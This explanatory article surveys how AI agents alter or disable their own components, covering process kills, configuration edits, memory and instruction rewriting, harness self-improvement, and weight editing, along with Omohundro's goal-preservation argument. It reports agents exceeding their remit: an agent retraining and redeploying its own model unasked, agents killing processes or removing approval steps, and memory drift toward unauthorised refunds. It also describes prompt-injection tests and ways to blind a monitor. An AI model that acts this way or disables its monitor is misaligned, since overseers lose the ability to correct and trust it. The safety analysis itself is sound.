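# AI agents that change or disable parts of themselves, and how partial failures spread

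## What counts as an AI agent changing itself

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and using tools. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent that handles a small firm's invoices may read the mail, open a spreadsheet, write to a customer and carry on the next morning. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learned to continue text from a huge body of text. The rest of the agent is ordinary software, made up of files on a disk, running processes and connections to other services. An agent with permission to edit files and run commands can often reach its own files and processes, which lets it change its instructions or stop the process it runs in.

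Programs that rewrite themselves are much older than AI agents. IBM's SSEC computer, demonstrated in January 1948, could alter its own instructions, though its users rarely used this ability. For AI, *EvoUndo* (2026) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design for a program that improves itself. Later versions were built on language models. The Gödel Agent of 2024 changes its own logic and the procedure it uses to improve itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a population of coding agents that have modified themselves, and it retains the changes that do well on tasks. Recent work has moved to the software around the model.

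### The model and the harness

A model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers. On its own, a model only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and permissions and carries out its actions. It repeatedly sends the model a prompt, takes the action specified in the reply and adds the result to the prompt for the next call. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) excludes from the harness the weights, the training data and the thing the agent works on, such as the code it is repairing.

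The harness has several parts. The configuration is the settings that the software reads, including which model to call and what the agent may do without asking. Memory is the information that the harness keeps from one session and gives to the model in a later one. Tools are the actions available to the agent, such as searching the web or writing a file. A monitor watches the agent's behaviour and reports problems to people. A supervisor checks whether other parts are running and restarts them when they fail, but it can miss an agent that is running and doing the wrong thing.

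An agent's abilities depend a good deal on its harness. In a comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. The set of tasks is small, but the weights were identical in both harnesses. An agent that edits its harness can therefore change its own abilities without training. The choice of model is usually a setting, so editing one line may even replace the model.

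### Where the line runs

Self-modification happens when an agent's own action makes a lasting change to a part that shapes its later behaviour. A part is any piece of an agent that someone can stop, restart or change separately, such as a process, a file, a tool, a memory store or a model.

Researchers define self-modification slightly differently. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) splits the agent at step *k* into a frozen model *M* and a changeable remainder *C<sub>k</sub>*, which holds the prompts, the tools, the code that coordinates them and any subordinate agents. Under this definition, a modification is valid only if it persists once adopted. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification as a change to a component that governs the agent's own learning and decision-making. It lists five such components: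 what the agent can represent, how it updates, its memory, its reward, and the rules by which it accepts further edits. An agent that changes those rules can keep performing well for a while yet become harder to correct.

Disabling a part means preventing it from doing its job by stopping, deleting, disconnecting or misconfiguring it. Restarting a process stops it and starts it again from whatever files are then on disk, so a restart can put an edit made weeks earlier into effect. Altering a part changes its content or settings. These categories overlap because an alteration can also disable a part. For example, a monitor with an absurdly high alarm threshold still runs but no longer does its job.

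Small changes can also add up. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, then removes the human approval requirement for that tool. They call this pattern "progressive envelope degradation", where the envelope is the harness viewed as a limit on what the model can do. Each edit may seem defensible when reviewed on its own.

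Users notice a complete shutdown, in which every part stops, but a partial shutdown can go undetected for a long time because some parts keep running. For example, an assistant without its memory store still answers questions, though somewhat less well.

Five awkward cases test the definition.

A note that an agent writes to itself counts as a self-change if the harness will show it to the model in later sessions, but not if it lasts only for the current session. Under this definition, any agent with long-term memory changes itself often, and mostly harmlessly. The definition includes notes because exempting them would also exempt a note that tells the agent to skip the approval step.

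An agent that deletes a tool it has never used is disabling part of itself. It is also modifying itself, because the deletion narrows what it can do later. Lack of use is weak evidence that a tool is useless. A standby part, such as a tool that restores files from a backup, may do nothing visible for years until a rare event requires it. Whether its loss matters depends on what makes a part vital, which is a separate question.

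An agent frees up memory on a crowded computer by stopping the largest process, unaware that it runs in that process. If nothing restarts the process, the change lasts and counts as the agent disabling a part of itself, because the definition doesn't require knowledge or intention. If a supervisor restarts the process seconds later from the same files, the agent has restarted without modifying itself. What the agent knew is relevant to a separate question, whether agents would do such a thing on purpose.

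If an agent edits a file that its software reads only at startup, the edit counts as the agent changing itself from the moment the agent saves it, even though behaviour stays the same until the restart. When an edit takes effect can depend on another setting. For example, OpenClaw is a program that connects a model to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack. According to OpenClaw's *Config hot reload*, its default mode applies a new choice of model or tools while the program runs, and restarts the program automatically for a new network port. In "off" mode, changes wait for the next manual restart.

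Finally, an agent may write a change that something else has to approve. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent writes a lasting update to its operating instructions, and an outside program keeps the update only if it improves the target cases without making protected cases worse. The update is a proposal until the program adopts it, and after that it seems fair to call the result self-modification under outside control.

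### An assistant with eight parts

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* does not prescribe a dependency graph for the space of possible changes, which would show which parts need which others. Working out those dependencies is most of the difficulty in predicting what breaks when an agent switches something off.

| Part | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text that names the next action | The gateway, to receive prompts and pass on actions |
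| Gateway process | Passes messages between the other parts | A valid configuration file, but only to start |
| Configuration file | Holds the settings | Nothing |
| Memory store | Keeps notes from earlier sessions | The gateway, to receive queries |
| File search | Searches files for keywords when the memory store fails | The gateway and the files |
| Monitor | Watches the assistant's behaviour and reports problems | The gateway and the alert channel |
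| Alert channel | Carries the monitor's reports to a person | The gateway |
| Supervisor | Restarts the gateway and other processes when they fail | Nothing inside the assistant |

Existing software has a similar arrangement. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one long-lived gateway that carries all the messages and is restarted by a service manager running outside it (launchd on macOS, systemd on Linux).

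One part depends on another if it needs the other to start, run or recover. It helps to distinguish these three kinds of dependency because they fail at different times.

The gateway has a start-time dependency on the configuration file. Suppose the model writes a malformed value into the file on Monday. Nothing happens, because the running gateway has already loaded its settings. On Thursday the computer reboots, and the gateway reads the file and fails to start. A test that damages the file and watches the assistant for an hour would miss this dependency. OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes similar behaviour. A running gateway skips an invalid edit and keeps the last settings it accepted. If a starting gateway finds a file it can't accept or automatically update, it exits with an error, and only diagnostic commands work after that. A missing file does less harm than a malformed one, because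 OpenClaw then uses safe defaults.

The alert channel has a run-time dependency on the gateway, so if the gateway stops, the channel fails at the same instant. People discover this only when they notice that an alert they should have received never arrived. The monitor may be working perfectly and still have no way to report that the gateway is down.

The model depends less on a part at run time if that part has a substitute. It needs some way to look things up, for example, but can use either the memory store or file search. However, a fallback that works smoothly hides the fault it covers. According to OpenClaw's *Memory search*, if the user hasn't chosen a search service and searching by meaning fails, the program falls back on keywords. If the user has named a particular outside service and it fails, the program reports memory as unavailable so that the user can see the fault.

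A recovery dependency is something a part needs to recover from a failure. The gateway needs the supervisor to restart it, but the supervisor cannot repair a configuration file. If only the model edits that file, and its commands travel through the gateway, then the gateway's recovery depends on the gateway itself, and the supervisor will keep restarting it into the same error until a person steps in. OpenClaw keeps a copy of the last settings that worked but does not restore it on a start or reload, so someone has to run a repair command.

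*A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (2026) warns more generally that a faulty self-modification can disable the process needed to recover from it. Carelessly replacing code can also create circular dependencies that surface only when the software reloads. These are engineering arguments, and the paper doesn't count how often such failures happen, though the mechanism is clear enough from the example.

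### How deep a change goes

Dependencies determine which parts stop working, but not whether an agent returns to its earlier behaviour after someone restores a changed part. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) addresses that question and divides a long-running agent into five layers that can change at different speeds.

| Layer | What it holds | How visible a change is | Reversibility (0 to 1) | Governance load |
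|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining | The base weights | Only through behaviour | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 2. Post-training alignment | Trained habits, such as what to refuse | Only through behaviour | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 3. Self-narrative | Role prompts and files that describe the agent's character | High | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 4. Memory | Stored notes and the rules for retrieving them | Medium | 0.35 | 0.61 |
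| 5. Weight modification | Further training that the agent's own behaviour feeds | Very low | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The self-narrative is the easiest layer to read and restore, even though it is in the middle of the numbering, because a reviewer can compare two versions of a character file line by line. Memory is also readable, but a reviewer can't tell from a note how strongly it will influence a later decision. New weights are the hardest to read and restore, because they change the part of the agent that interprets its instructions.

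"Governance load" is Tallam's score for how hard a layer is to oversee. The formula multiplies how often the layer changes by how strongly it affects the other layers and by one minus its reversibility, then divides by its visibility plus 0.05. For memory this gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.65 / 0.60, or about 0.61. Nobody measured these inputs. Tallam acknowledges choosing them to illustrate the idea, and other choices would change the ranking. The table can serve as a checklist of questions to ask about a change.

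Tallam's central argument, the ratchet problem, is that simply undoing a change achieves less the longer the change has been in place. Suppose someone adds "be decisive, skip the caveats" to the assistant's standing instructions. Over the next month, the assistant follows the new instruction and stores notes that reflect it. Restoring the old instructions takes a minute, but the notes remain, and the model reads them every day. If the operator has meanwhile trained the model on the month's conversations, the change is also in the weights. Tallam concludes that people should review an agent at the pace of its deepest changing layer.

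Tallam tested part of this in a small experiment. GPT-4.1-mini answered five workplace questions, such as whether to rush out a security patch, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7 for how decisive and free of caveats they were. The score was 2.0 with a careful self-description and no memory, and 7.0 with a decisive self-description, whether or not the model also had memories built up under it. When Tallam restored the careful description but kept those memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the shift remained: (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

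The test used only one model and five questions, with another model as judge. Its missing control condition is a bigger problem than its small size. The memories came from messages in which a user asked for speed, including one that explicitly asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent that had kept the careful description throughout might have stored and followed the same request, but no condition tested this. The 0.68 therefore shows that memory can outweigh a restored self-description, but not how much the edit contributed to that memory.

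A follow-up with two other small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, measured how far answers moved from the original ones, without a judge. About 0.78 and 0.80 of the difference in meaning remained after the restoration. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the "memory" was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers, written beforehand and identical whatever the self-description. The edit therefore could not affect the memory, and the remaining difference measures the effect of adding 50 items to the prompt. Tallam concedes that the pilot cannot separate leftover memory from a general sensitivity to changed context, and plans a larger study with cleared memory and with neutral filler text. Neither experiment trained any weights, so only argument supports the claim about the fifth layer.

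Neither experiment tried the obvious remedy of restoring the memory along with the instructions. This should work for an agent whose weights have not changed, because the model would receive exactly the same text as before. *ChronoMem* (2026) implements this kind of rollback by saving snapshots of an agent's whole long-term memory, any of which can be restored. Rolling back also loses anything useful the agent stored after the snapshot.

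Even a perfect rollback of an agent does not undo its effects on the outside world. If the assistant told a customer that a refund was on its way, restoring all its files would not unsend the message. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion. According to the survey, rollback is the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and undoing outside effects is rarer still.

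## How current agents switch off, restart and alter their own parts

An agent that can run commands and edit files can stop its own process, edit its settings, rewrite its notes, instructions and harness code, or replace its model. Some of these changes are much easier to undo than others. A restart usually brings back a stopped process, but undoing a change to the model requires a saved copy of the old weights.

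The type of evidence also varies. Users have reported agents accidentally stopping their own processes. Product documentation shows how an agent can change its configuration, but not how often agents do so. Researchers have run experiments on changes to memory, harness code and models.

### Stopping a process by name

An operating system gives each running process a number and a name. The number is unique while the process runs, but the name is usually that of the program, so many processes can share it. Some coding agents run on Node, a program that executes JavaScript, and so do many of the web applications they work on. If an agent tries to restart a stuck web server by running `pkill node`, the command stops every process called node that the agent has permission to stop, which may include the one running the agent.

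A user of Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent, reported this accident, in which stopping "node" by name crashed the whole environment. The post is two sentences long and includes no log, so it shows little more than that a user saw it happen.

Another bug report concerns Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line. The agent seems to have drafted the report, since the text describes tool calls in the first person and mentions "the user" separately. The agent was trying to stop a running application so that it could rebuild it, and it force-stopped every process named node or dotnet that had started in the last three hours. According to the report, these included the process running Copilot CLI or one of its child processes. The next two tool calls returned only a message about an interruption. The agent took this for a faulty tool until the user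 asked whether it was still there. It had done the same thing earlier in the conversation.

The diagnosis is plausible but uncertain, because later tool calls still returned results, which would have been impossible if the main process had died for good. The command may have stopped only a shell or another subordinate process. Copilot's standing instructions already required the model to stop processes by number and banned commands that stop them by name. The agent's command selected processes by name and then passed their numbers to the stop command, which arguably satisfied the wording, and no software checked the command before it ran.

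An agent can also shut itself down with a command that doesn't match its own name. *Background process termination crashes Claude Code in Docker containers*, a summary of a user's bug report, describes a fault in Anthropic's coding agent when it runs inside a container, an isolated environment for running software. Stopping a background process crashed Claude Code too, whether the user or the agent gave the command. The exit code, 137, means that the operating system killed the program outright. Starting the background server in a separate session prevented the crash, which suggests that the stop signal had been reaching a whole group of processes, including the agent. However, Claude Code could then no longer monitor the server or report on it.

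Sometimes the agent keeps running but hangs. In *IDE bug. Agent is waiting sandbox response?*, zhaoxi2000 reported that an agent in Cursor, another coding tool, was stuck waiting. According to the reply, this is a known issue. When a command kills other processes, those processes can delay the signal that the command has finished, so the agent keeps waiting. Clicking "Cancel" frees it.

In all these reports, the agent or the user was trying to stop something else, such as a server, and stopped the agent by accident. *Agent YOLO mode gone wild*, another thread on Cursor's forum, describes an agent that stopped the program it meant to stop. The agent had permission to run commands without asking, and it stopped Visual Studio, a separate programming environment, apparently because it judged that program to be interfering with its tests. The reports don't establish how common either kind of incident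 is, because users rarely post about processes that stopped correctly.

The consequences depend on which parts share a name. Suppose the eight-part assistant's gateway and monitor both run on Node. One careless command then stops both the gateway and the monitor that should have reported the problem. A supervisor running under a different name restarts both within seconds, but if it also runs on Node, all three stay down until a person notices.

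### Changing settings and installing updates

Changing a configuration takes more deliberate steps than sending a badly aimed stop command, and the change lasts. OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* documents how software changes OpenClaw's settings while the gateway is running. The software first calls `config.schema.lookup` to find out which fields and values a part of the configuration allows. It then calls `config.get`, which returns the current settings and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from them.

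The software sends `config.patch` to change a few fields and `config.apply` to replace the entire configuration. A patch merges new values with the existing settings, and a value of `null` deletes a field. Once a configuration file exists, both commands must include its hash. If someone else has edited the file since, the hash no longer matches and the gateway rejects the change, so an agent can't overwrite an edit it hasn't read.

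An agent doesn't necessarily have all these commands. OpenClaw's documentation describes the built-in gateway tool as reading settings, but the documentation's example of a patch is an ordinary shell command, which an agent with shell access could run if its credentials allowed. The gateway also watches the configuration file for changes, so an agent that can write to the file may not need the commands.

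OpenClaw lists when each type of setting takes effect under the default reload mode:

| What changes | What happens |
|---|---|
| Model, tools or session settings | The running gateway applies the change |
| A messaging channel, such as WhatsApp | That channel restarts |
| Scheduled jobs or the periodic wake-up call | That subsystem restarts |
| Network port or login method | The whole gateway restarts |
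| Browser settings or newly installed plugins | The whole gateway restarts |

Plugins can override these rules, so the same edit may restart one installation and not another.

Changing a single number can disable part of an agent. By default, OpenClaw checks its messaging channels every five minutes and restarts those that look stale, up to ten times an hour. Setting the interval to zero turns off these restarts for all channels. The channels keep working, so nobody would notice the change until one stalled. Whether an agent should be able to edit such a setting is part of the wider question of which settings need protection.

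OpenClaw has several safeguards against accidental deletions. If a patch would remove entries from a list, such as the people allowed to message the assistant, the gateway rejects it unless the caller names that exact list as one it intends to shorten. This guards against an agent reading a truncated copy of the settings and writing it back. OpenClaw also blocks writes that shrink the whole file by more than half, unless the caller explicitly permits destructive changes. These checks are much less effective against deliberate deletions, because the agent can supply the permission itself.

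An agent can save a change to its settings without the change taking effect. `config.patch` normally waits until the running gateway has applied the new settings, while `config.set` confirms only that the file is on disk. Some reloads wait for unrelated work to finish. If the gateway saves a change but fails to apply it, the file no longer matches the running program, and an agent that checked only the file would wrongly conclude that its edit had worked. Repeating the same patch may do nothing, since the file already holds the new values, so the agent has to use `config.apply` or a restart instead.

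OpenClaw can also replace its own program code with a newer release through the command `update.run`, which installs the update and restarts the gateway. The caller can attach a message for the session to act on after the restart, which gives the agent one turn to check that everything still works. The command `update.status` reports which version is now running. The gateway slows restart loops, without fixing their cause, by accepting at most three such control commands a minute from one device and address and leaving at least 30 seconds between restarts.

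### Rewriting notes and instructions

OpenClaw keeps an agent's core behavioural instructions in a text file called SOUL, which the agent can edit. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to this file when agents interact with other agents. They put OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote, for 48 hours. The agents ran on four models. Each agent began with a SOUL file that set a low, medium or high level of caution, from trusting other users unconditionally to being required to verify their claims.

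The agents stored what they picked up in six places: the current conversation, new text files, logs, Python code, the SOUL file, and the files that describe their skills. A reviewer who compared only versions of the SOUL file would miss much of the change. Agents on MiniMax-M2.1 rewrote their SOUL files most actively, while those on less capable models mostly read posts without changing their own settings. A very cautious starting file strongly reduced rewriting, which suggests that an agent's initial instructions affect how readily it changes them.

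Liu and colleagues then tested whether the rewriting had made agents easier to attack. They prepared 30 web pages with hidden instructions, such as to hand over passwords or register on another site. They gave all four models the SOUL file that the medium-caution MiniMax agent had rewritten and compared the results with those from before the change. The table converts their percentages to numbers of successful attacks.

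| Model | Successful attacks before, out of 30 | With MiniMax's rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 10 |

Liu and colleagues' test is too narrow to support their conclusion that this kind of self-modification preserves safety. Two of the four differences amount to a single attack. Three of the models received a file that another model had written, so the results for those three measure the effect of that file, not of self-modification.

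The content of the site probably mattered as well. Liu and colleagues had an agent classify the 100 most popular posts, and 34 discussed safety awareness. They think this is why the agents became more suspicious. If so, agents on a site full of bad advice might have changed for the worse, but the experiment didn't include such a site. It also tested only resistance to hidden instructions, so an agent that became harder to trick could still rewrite its own approval rules.

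In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues found clear harm from memory. They call the process "misevolution", Shao and colleagues' (2025) term for an agent's gradual drift from its intended behaviour as it learns from its own results. An agent stores actions that earned good feedback, retrieves them when a similar request comes in, and repeats them where they are inappropriate. For example, a customer-service agent that gets high ratings whenever it offers a refund may start to offer refunds that nobody authorised.

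One study tested 11 models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a new request and a list of past actions with feedback, which served as the model's memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each response was unsafe. In customer service, ten of the models gave unsafe responses in 0 or 10% of cases without the memories and in 90 or 100% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without memories. The effect was smaller in finance, with rates between 0 and 60%. In sales, the same ten models gave unsafe responses in 40 to 80% of cases even without memories, so the sales results show less about the effect of memory.

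A safety reminder in the prompt reduced GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses in sales from 100% to zero but left its rate in customer service at 100%. Two other models' rates in sales rose by 20 points with the reminder. With apparently ten cases per field, a difference of 10 or 20 points could easily be chance, but a jump from zero to 100% could not. Because the researchers designed the lists of experiences, the experiment shows what a skewed memory does to a model but gives less information about how often an agent would accumulate one on its own.

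Liu and colleagues ran similar tests on tools. In 25 cases, an agent wrote a tool for one task, saved it, and then faced a similar but more sensitive task. Depending on the model, it reused the tool with an unsafe result in 24 to 56% of cases. In 371 other cases, the agent looked for ready-made code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and found a project containing malicious code. It used the project in 82 to 95% of cases.

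All these rates were zero before the researchers allowed the agents to save tools and adopt outside code, but the reuse rate had to be zero because an agent with no saved tools can't misuse one. That makes the comparison less informative than the effect of a safety reminder, which cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's use of malicious projects from 86% to 3% but left its unsafe reuse of its own tools at 40%. A warning about suspicious code seems to work better on outside code than on code the agent wrote and saved earlier.

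### Rewriting the harness

An agent that edits its own code can fix faults that it couldn't fix by editing text. It can use a note to instruct the model to run the tests before replying, but it has to edit the program to change the order in which the harness calls its tools. Editing code is also riskier, because one misplaced bracket may stop the agent from starting, whereas an agent with a badly worded note still works.

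The systems in this area deal with that risk by testing each edit on a new version before relying on it. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, describe the loop that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses:

1. The current agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and a test program scores its solutions.
2. A model reads the records of those attempts and proposes a change to the agent in ordinary language.
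3. The agent, using its own coding tools, writes the change into a new version of itself.
4. The new version attempts the tasks, and its score affects how likely the system is to build on it later.

Low-scoring versions still have a small chance of being selected, because a poor version sometimes leads to a better one. A new version takes effect only when the system runs it, and the old versions stay in the archive. An edit that stops a version from working therefore ends only that branch of the family tree.

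How often edits fail depends on the model. Roesner and Kohno ran the system with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B, which were good enough to edit it. Weaker models, such as the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, produced broken patches. A high final score can follow many failed edits, because the loop abandons them. Those failures matter to anyone who wants to use the same method on a live agent without an archive.

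The Self-Improving Coding Agent of 2025 works in a similar way but can edit its whole codebase, including the prompts that steer each part of the agent (*A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, 2025). According to tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), it early on replaced a tool that rewrote whole files with one that changed only the relevant lines. By the ninth round, it had added a tool for finding named pieces of code in large projects. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* reports that the agent's success rate rose from 17% to 53% on a random selection of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The agent ran on an earlier generation of models, so the score is of less lasting interest than the kind of edits it made, which were sensible improvements to ordinary tools that a human programmer would also make.

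Live-SWE-agent changes its harness in the middle of a task. According to tianpan.co, it adds tools when it finds that it needs them and drops approaches that aren't working. These changes help with the current task but leave little time to test the new code on anything else.

An agent can also damage its ability to make further edits without lowering its test score. Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology found that a high-scoring agent may produce weaker descendants than a mediocre one, as The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* explains. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine, presented in 2025, therefore estimates how well all the descendants of a version perform and uses the estimate to choose which version to develop. With GPT-5-mini as its model, the system solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a strong result for that model at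 the time.

Hyperagents, a 2026 successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, can edit its own procedure for making edits. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes a single program with one part that performs tasks and another that modifies the whole program, including itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed procedure for proposing changes, which worked for programming because an agent that programs better also writes better edits. Getting better at judging scientific papers doesn't improve an agent's edits, and the earlier system scored close to zero outside programming unless people adapted it by hand.

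Hyperagents raised its score from 0.084 to 0.267 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, about as good a result as the original system's. Its score for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an established fixed system. Its score for designing rewards for a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The starting agent made only one call to a language model per task, so there was plenty of room to improve. Still, the gains show that an agent can usefully edit its own editing procedure. One bad edit to that procedure can also weaken every later edit in that branch, but the archive of older versions keeps the damage from being permanent.

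AI companies now make similar claims about their own products. The Chinese AI company MiniMax had its M2.7 model improve another model's coding performance over more than 100 rounds. In each round, M2.7 analysed failures, changed code, ran tests and kept or discarded the result. MiniMax claims a 30% gain on its internal tests, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. Cline's *recursive self improvement for coding agents* describes a 17-hour run, led by GPT-5.6 Sol, in which Cline's coding agent proposed a change to its own code. Cline reports a resulting score of 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

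Cline's run used about a billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), 600 million of them in repeated test runs. If the agent tuned itself on the same tasks used for its final score, some of the gain may be specific to those tasks. Neither company's result is an independent measurement.

The method relies on sound tests. Roesner and Kohno showed that an attacker who supplies the test tasks can lead such agents to adopt insecure coding practices, which sometimes persist through later rounds on clean tasks.

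### Changing the model

An agent can change its model by training it, by editing its weights directly, or by changing a setting to point to a different model. Fine-tuning, the usual way to train a finished model further, adjusts its weights using a smaller set of examples. SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues released in June 2025, has a model write its own training examples and then trains it on them, as The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) summarises. Ordinary training software makes the changes to the weights.

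In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular reported a test in which an agent did this without being told to. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, a coding agent running on one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models maintained an application that translated ordinary language into "kelp", a query language Irregular had invented. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers about kelp, asked it to make sure the application handled such queries, and gave it full access to the command line.

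The agent fine-tuned the model and put the new version into service, although it could have changed the application's code instead. The same model powered both the application and the agent, so the agent had also replaced its own model. Irregular calls this "agentic self-modification", meaning that an agent changes the model in use without being explicitly told to train or replace one.

Teaching the model the invented language was a reasonable repair, since no model could have learned it in its original training. The problem was that the agent and the program it was repairing shared a model, so the repair changed both. TechRadar doesn't report how many times the test was run or whether the agent recognised that it was changing itself. The test therefore shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens or whether an agent would do it knowingly.

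Irregular had planted six made-up private values in the training data, and the retrained model could reproduce three of them: an access key, an email address and a home address. Anyone who could question the model might have obtained these without seeing the data. Deleting the data afterwards wouldn't remove the values from the model's weights, so a proper rollback would have to restore the earlier model.

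In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) worked with models from the Qwen3.5 family, whose answers to mathematics problems often ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. They asked the models to fix this by editing their own weights. A model could write code to inspect and alter the weights, and it could run the original and edited versions on the same problems up to 20 times. The software blocked all training methods, so the model had to decide for itself which weights to change. The researchers also gave each model a copy of itself with a small block of weights overwritten by noise, and asked it to repair the damage.

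The table gives accuracy on problems the models had not seen, except that the figure for the 4B model's edit of itself comes from that model's own tests. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

| Model size | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4B | 44.1% to 0%, then withdrew the edit | 0% to 0% |
| 9B | 47.5% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
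| 27B | 57.2% to 58.3%; in a later series, up to 63.8% | 0% to 33.0% |

In the failed attempts, the 4B and 9B models added random noise to parts of their weights and guessed again when the results were bad. The 9B model submitted an edit that destroyed its ability to solve the problems. It had tested the edit only on problems that the original model already got wrong, so the test could detect improvements but not losses. Any agent that tests a repair only against the original fault runs the same risk.

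The 27B model worked more methodically. It compared its internal activity on answers that finished with its activity on answers that hit the length limit, then slightly weakened the difference in one early layer. This raised its score by 1.1 points. In the later series, the software tested each edit once on problems the model could not otherwise use, and the model then chose whether to submit the edit. It chose not to in five of the first eight sessions. Its best edit changed one setting in every layer of one type and raised the score by 6.6 points. Fewer answers then hit the length limit, so the gain may come more from finishing within the limit than from better mathematics.

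The 27B model's repair of the damaged copy both helped and harmed it. The model correctly found the damaged matrix, a table of weights in layer 30, and capped its extreme values, but it also made the same kind of change to 19 healthy matrices. With all these changes, accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so most of the remaining loss came from the unnecessary changes. The model had tested the repaired copy against one that solved nothing, so any partial repair looked like a success.

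Fan and colleagues say the model in use improved steadily over eight sessions, but each session started from the original weights. The Rio Times points out that the gains therefore don't accumulate, and it had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026. In each session, the model doing the editing also kept its original weights, and the edit affected only the test runs. The result is closer to a proposal for a new model than to an agent altering itself as it works, and Fan and colleagues ask for a person to approve every such model.

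### What an agent can reach

Most agents can't do what the 27B model did, because they have no access to their weights. An agent on a hosted model sends text to a provider's computers and gets text back, so the weights never reach the machine it controls. Salesforce notes that retraining a leading model's core weights is usually up to the provider, although providers are offering more fine-tuning as a managed service. An agent with the credentials for such a service could order a training job without handling the weights. Without those credentials, an agent that can edit its configuration may still be able to switch to another hosted model, which also changes its behaviour.

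Permissions limit how an agent can change its other parts. GitHub calls permission prompts, in which the program asks the user before the agent acts, "a key safety mechanism" for agents that run on the user's own computer. Users can easily turn these prompts off. According to GitHub's *Command-line commands*, a Copilot CLI user can type `/add-dir` to give the agent access to another folder, or `/allow-all` to approve all its tools, file paths and web addresses at once. If the added folder contains the agent's own settings, the user has also given the agent a way to change itself, perhaps without realising it.

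Blocking particular commands leaves an agent other ways to stop a process. The reply in *Agent YOLO mode gone wild* recommends blocking `kill`, `taskkill` and similar commands, which would catch the obvious cases. But the Copilot report lists half a dozen other methods on Windows and Unix systems, and an agent that can write and run a program can create more. An agent allowed to run arbitrary code can therefore usually stop or alter anything its user account can reach. Irregular's agent had full shell access and ran on an open-weight model that it could retrain and redeploy, so neither of the usual limits applied.

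## Whether a goal-directed agent would disable part of itself

Irregular's agent had enough access to retrain its own model, and it did so. Another agent with the same access might have left its model alone. Whether an agent with such access changes or disables part of itself depends on how it compares a future with that part to a future without it.

An agent can disable part of itself by choice, by mistake or as a side effect of a task. It does so by choice if it correctly predicts the consequences and still scores the future without the part higher. It does so by mistake if it considers the change but mispredicts the consequences. It does so as a side effect if it doesn't consider the part at all, as with the coding agents that stopped every process named node while trying to stop something else. Words such as "want" and "prefer" refer only to which action an agent selects, not to feelings.

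### The argument for self-protection

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, summarise his reasoning and turn it into mathematics. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A goal-directed agent picks the action that it expects to serve its goal best.
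2. Later progress towards the goal depends on what future versions of the agent do.
3. A future version with the same goal is more likely to achieve it than a version with a different goal.
4. The agent judges a proposed change by the goal it has now.
5. It therefore rejects changes to its goal.

The fourth step is the easiest for an agent's design to break. Suppose an edit would make the invoice assistant value an empty inbox instead of correctly paid invoices. After the edit, the assistant could delete all its mail and get a perfect score. The edit is terrible by the assistant's present goal, because suppliers would go unpaid, but an agent that judged the edit by its future goal would accept it.

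The same reasoning applies to an agent's parts, but it gives the agent less reason to keep them. An agent has a reason to keep a part only if the part helps its goal more than it hinders it. The assistant can't do anything without its gateway, so it has a strong reason to keep the gateway. It has less reason to keep file search while the memory store works. It may have no reason to keep the monitor, because the monitor's reports help the firm but may do nothing for the agent's own goal, or may lead someone to interrupt the agent.

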